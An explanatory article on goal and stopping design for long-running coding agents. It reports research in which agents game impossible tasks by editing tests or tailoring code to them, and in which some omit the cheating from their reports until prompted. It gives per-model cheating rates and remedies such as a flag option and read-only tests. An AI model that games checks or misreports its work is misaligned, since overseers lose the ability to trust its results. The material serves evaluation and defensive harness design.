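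The goal should also include the uncertainty in the noise figure. If that figure comes from only 50 pairs of repeated measurements, the target has to be looser, at about 0.97%.

### Giving agents a way out of impossible tasks

The best evidence for permitting such endings comes from coding tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tasks so that an agent could pass the tests only by violating the written specification. The tasks were 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 bugs in real software, all from existing benchmarks. A language model changed the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different answer for the same input.

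For the software tasks, the researchers kept only the altered tests that failed both with the known correct fix and with no fix. The standard instructions told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. Agents cheated by changing the tests or tailoring their code to them.

The eight models were the leading ones of 2025, and newer versions have since replaced them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Cheating was most common on the software tasks that were easiest in their original form.

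When agents could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, average cheating on the conflicting software tasks, which were impossible, was 38%, compared with 33% when they could submit only once. Honest success on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One let the agent flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run immediately, and the other was stricter wording.

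| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option to stop and flag the task | Conflicting software tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Conflicting software tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Strictest wording instead of loosest | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest wording instead of loosest | Conflicting puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |

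The option to flag a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on half of the conflicting software tasks when it lacked that option. Making the tests read-only worked better for that model because it cheated mainly by editing them. A harness can also make validation data read-only, which is safer than relying on the sentence that forbids changes.

The loosest instruction was to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest was to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to pass. The wording made no significant difference to success on the unaltered puzzles.

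GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting software tasks. Its instructions told it to stop at a flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions for more work. When the harness also offered an action that ended the run, the rate fell to 9%. Permission to stop seems to work much better when the agent can act on it, so each ending in the goal should be one the harness will accept.

### Results on newer models

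Models released in 2026 vary greatly. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but they also said they would accept the task when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
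|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti then told the agent, in a short added passage, that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, that it should leave such a test failing and explain why, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts, and the agent reported the conflict in 279. Under the original wording, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of comparable attempts. They added this experiment after seeing their main results, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

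The zeros for the two Claude models don't hold in every test. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that on ImpossibleBench's own puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Stronger models generally cheated more among those that Zhong and colleagues tested, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw no clear trend with capability in one of its evaluations. It attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

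Ghosh's results also show why the goal should include a request for a report. When the harness prompted the models for one after the task, they disclosed the cheating in all 55 cases. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases before that prompt.

### How noise differs from a contradictory test

An agent can discover that a test contradicts the specification by reading the two together. Ozer and Nti found that in 97% of the attempts that ended in cheating, the agent had recognized the conflict in its reasoning. Noise leaves no such contradiction to find. The agent sees only an error that won't fall, which could also mean that it has overlooked the right formula. An option to declare the target out of reach is therefore of little use unless the agent has, or can make, an estimate of the lowest error the noise allows.

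The evidence that a target is out of reach also varies in strength. If two tests require different answers for the same input, no honest solution can pass both. An estimated limit of 92.3% makes 95% accuracy very unlikely, but the estimate has its own error. Every pass on an ImpossibleBench task is a cheat, but a classifier can pass a noisy validation set by luck, without cheating.

For these reasons, the percentages from the coding tests don't predict how often an agent would fake a result on noisy data, but they show that the same model can behave very differently once it has an acceptable way to fail.

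### How Claude Code and Codex end a goal

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a /goal command that keeps the agent working over many turns. According to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), OpenAI added its version in April 2026. Both products let a run end without success, but they differ in who decides to end it.

| Ending | Claude Code | Codex |
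|---|---|---|
| Success | A separate small model judges that the condition holds | The agent marks the goal complete after checking the evidence |
| Failure | The small model judges that the condition can never hold | The agent marks the goal blocked |
| Budget | The user writes a turn or time limit into the condition, and the small model judges it | The software counts tokens against a budget |
| Inactivity | The loop stops after several turns without a tool call | After one continuation without a tool call, the software doesn't start another automatically |

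The last of these won't help with most unreachable accuracy targets, because an agent that keeps trying new settings makes plenty of tool calls.

In Claude Code, the small model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a reason. If the condition is not yet met, the reason guides the agent's next turn. If the model judges the condition impossible, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

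Anthropic says this model can't run commands or open files, so it can use only what has appeared in the conversation. It is unlikely to detect that noise rules out a target unless the noise estimate appears there too. The user should put the estimate in the condition, which can be up to 4,000 characters, and have the agent print the harness's score after every attempt.

Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. This limit is weaker than a cap in the harness, because a model decides whether it applies, and resuming a saved session resets the software's turn count. The software may also log a run that stops at turn 20 as achieved, because the run has satisfied a condition such as "95% accuracy, or stop after 20 turns". The user would have to read the final report to find out whether the run reached 95% accuracy or only the turn limit.

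OpenAI recommends that a goal for Codex specify the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to stop because it is blocked. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and name the next useful step. OpenAI says that stopping this way doesn't count as completing the goal. luna-shi explains in *Codex Source Dive (II)* that the agent cannot change its own budget.

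Codex's built-in definition of "blocked" is strict. According to instructions quoted in an analysis of its source code on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the model may declare a goal blocked only if the same obstacle has stopped it for at least three turns in a row and it can't make progress without the user or some outside change. It must not do so "merely because the work is hard, slow, uncertain, incomplete", and it must not redefine success as something easier.

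These rules prevent an agent from quitting at the first difficulty or quietly lowering the target. But an agent whose classifier is stuck at 92% could reasonably conclude that the work is merely hard, and carry on until its budget runs out. The user can prevent this by defining in the goal what counts as blocked: "If the best score is within 1 point of the estimated limit and three different approaches have failed to improve it, treat the goal as blocked by the data."

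OpenAI's examples differ in whether they let the agent stop short of the goal. The starter prompt in OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells Codex to complete an objective "without stopping until" it reaches a verifiable end state, and gives no other condition for stopping. A later example on the same page, for improving prompts to reach a target score, also lets Codex stop when further changes would need guidance about the product or its policies. Another agent, Hermes, has a turn budget that ends the goal even if its judge model never accepts the result, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*.

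### When the agent should keep going

Forbidding the agent to stop makes sense in some runs. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of statistical model that predict well and that a language model can understand from a printed description. Their prompt told the agent not to ask whether it should continue, and added, "Run until manually stopped. Always keep going." If the agent stopped anyway, the software sent it "Continue."

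This worked because the agents had no fixed score to reach. Any improvement was useful, and the researchers ended each run when they had enough, typically after 50 to 200 rounds. The final experiments generated about 70 million tokens, and the best new models also did well on data and tests not used in the search. If the same wording came with a 95% accuracy target on data that allow at most 92.3%, and nobody was watching, only the budget would end the run.

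The usual objection to making it easy for agents to stop is that they will stop too soon. Zhong and colleagues report only a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks when agents could flag a problem, but their agents had to identify an error in the task, which is harder to invent than a limit set by noise. When Lin and colleagues asked models during successful runs whether they could still finish, the models wrongly answered "impossible" 2.2–6.6% of the time.

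A claim that the target is out of reach should therefore come with evidence:

1. An estimate of the limit, with its range, that leaves the target outside.
2. A best score close to that limit. A classifier stuck at 85% when the limit is 92.3% has some other problem as well.
3. Several approaches that really differ, such as another type of model or new input features, with no real gain from any of them.

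The first is enough to show that the target is out of reach. The other two show that the agent has got most of what the data offer, so the target can change and the run can also end.

The agent shouldn't be the only source of the noise estimate. If it mistakes 1% noise for 5%, an equation with a 4% error looks as good as the data allow. The harness can calculate the limit from repeated measurements or audited labels before the run, and check the agent's reported scores against its own log. A second model can read the log to see whether the approaches the agent tried were different from each other. A person should decide whether to lower the target or pay for better data, because that depends on what the result is for.

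If the agent claims the target is out of reach on weak evidence, the harness can reject the claim once, tell the agent what is missing and let it continue within the same budget. Xia and colleagues do something similar when they restart an agent that has given up. If the second claim is no better supported, the harness should end the run and record it as "not met" rather than "out of reach".

Whether an agent should keep trying depends on how likely more calls are to succeed and how much a success is worth. Suppose a claim that the target is impossible is 90% likely to be right, and that if it is wrong, ten more calls would succeed 30% of the time. Those calls have a 3% chance of success, so they are worth making only if a success is worth more than about 333 calls. That could be true of a scientific discovery, or of a run where each call costs a fraction of a cent, but it is rarely true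 of a routine classifier.

### A final report for the 95% classifier

The harness should fill in the scores and the number of calls from its own log, leaving the agent to explain them. For the classifier example, a good final report might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Status | Target of 95% not met, and probably out of reach with the current labels |
| Best confirmed score | 91.8% (918 of 1,000 held-out cases), with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 93.4% |
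| Best validation score | 92.6% on 1,000 other cases; probably a little high, as the best of 21 attempts |
| Estimated limit | 92.3%, with a plausible range of 90.4% to 94.2% |
| Basis for the limit | An audit found 20 wrong labels in a random sample of 400, and the best possible classifier would get an estimated 3% of cases wrong even with correct labels |
| Calls used | 24 of 30: 21 attempts, two repeats with new random seeds, and one submission |
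| Reason for stopping | Eight attempts in a row without a gain of more than 1 point |
| Approaches tried | Decision trees, a neural network, a combination of the two, and new input features |
| What better data would change | Correct labels would raise the limit to about 97%; more searching with the current labels would not raise it |
| Next step | Correct the labels of the held-out cases and score this classifier again before training another |

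The recommended next step could save the user a second run. By the formula for wrong labels, if 5% of them are wrong at random, a classifier with a true error of e has a measured error of

0.05 + 0.9e.

A measured error of 8.2% gives an e of about 3.6%, so the classifier may already be right in about 96.4% of cases. The audit's range of 3% to 7% wrong labels puts its accuracy between about 94.5% and 98.6%, before allowing for chance in the held-out score. An expert who relabels the 1,000 held-out cases without seeing the classifier's answers could therefore find that it meets the 95% target. But if the labels contain systematic mistakes that the classifier has learned to copy, the corrected score could be lower than 91.8%.
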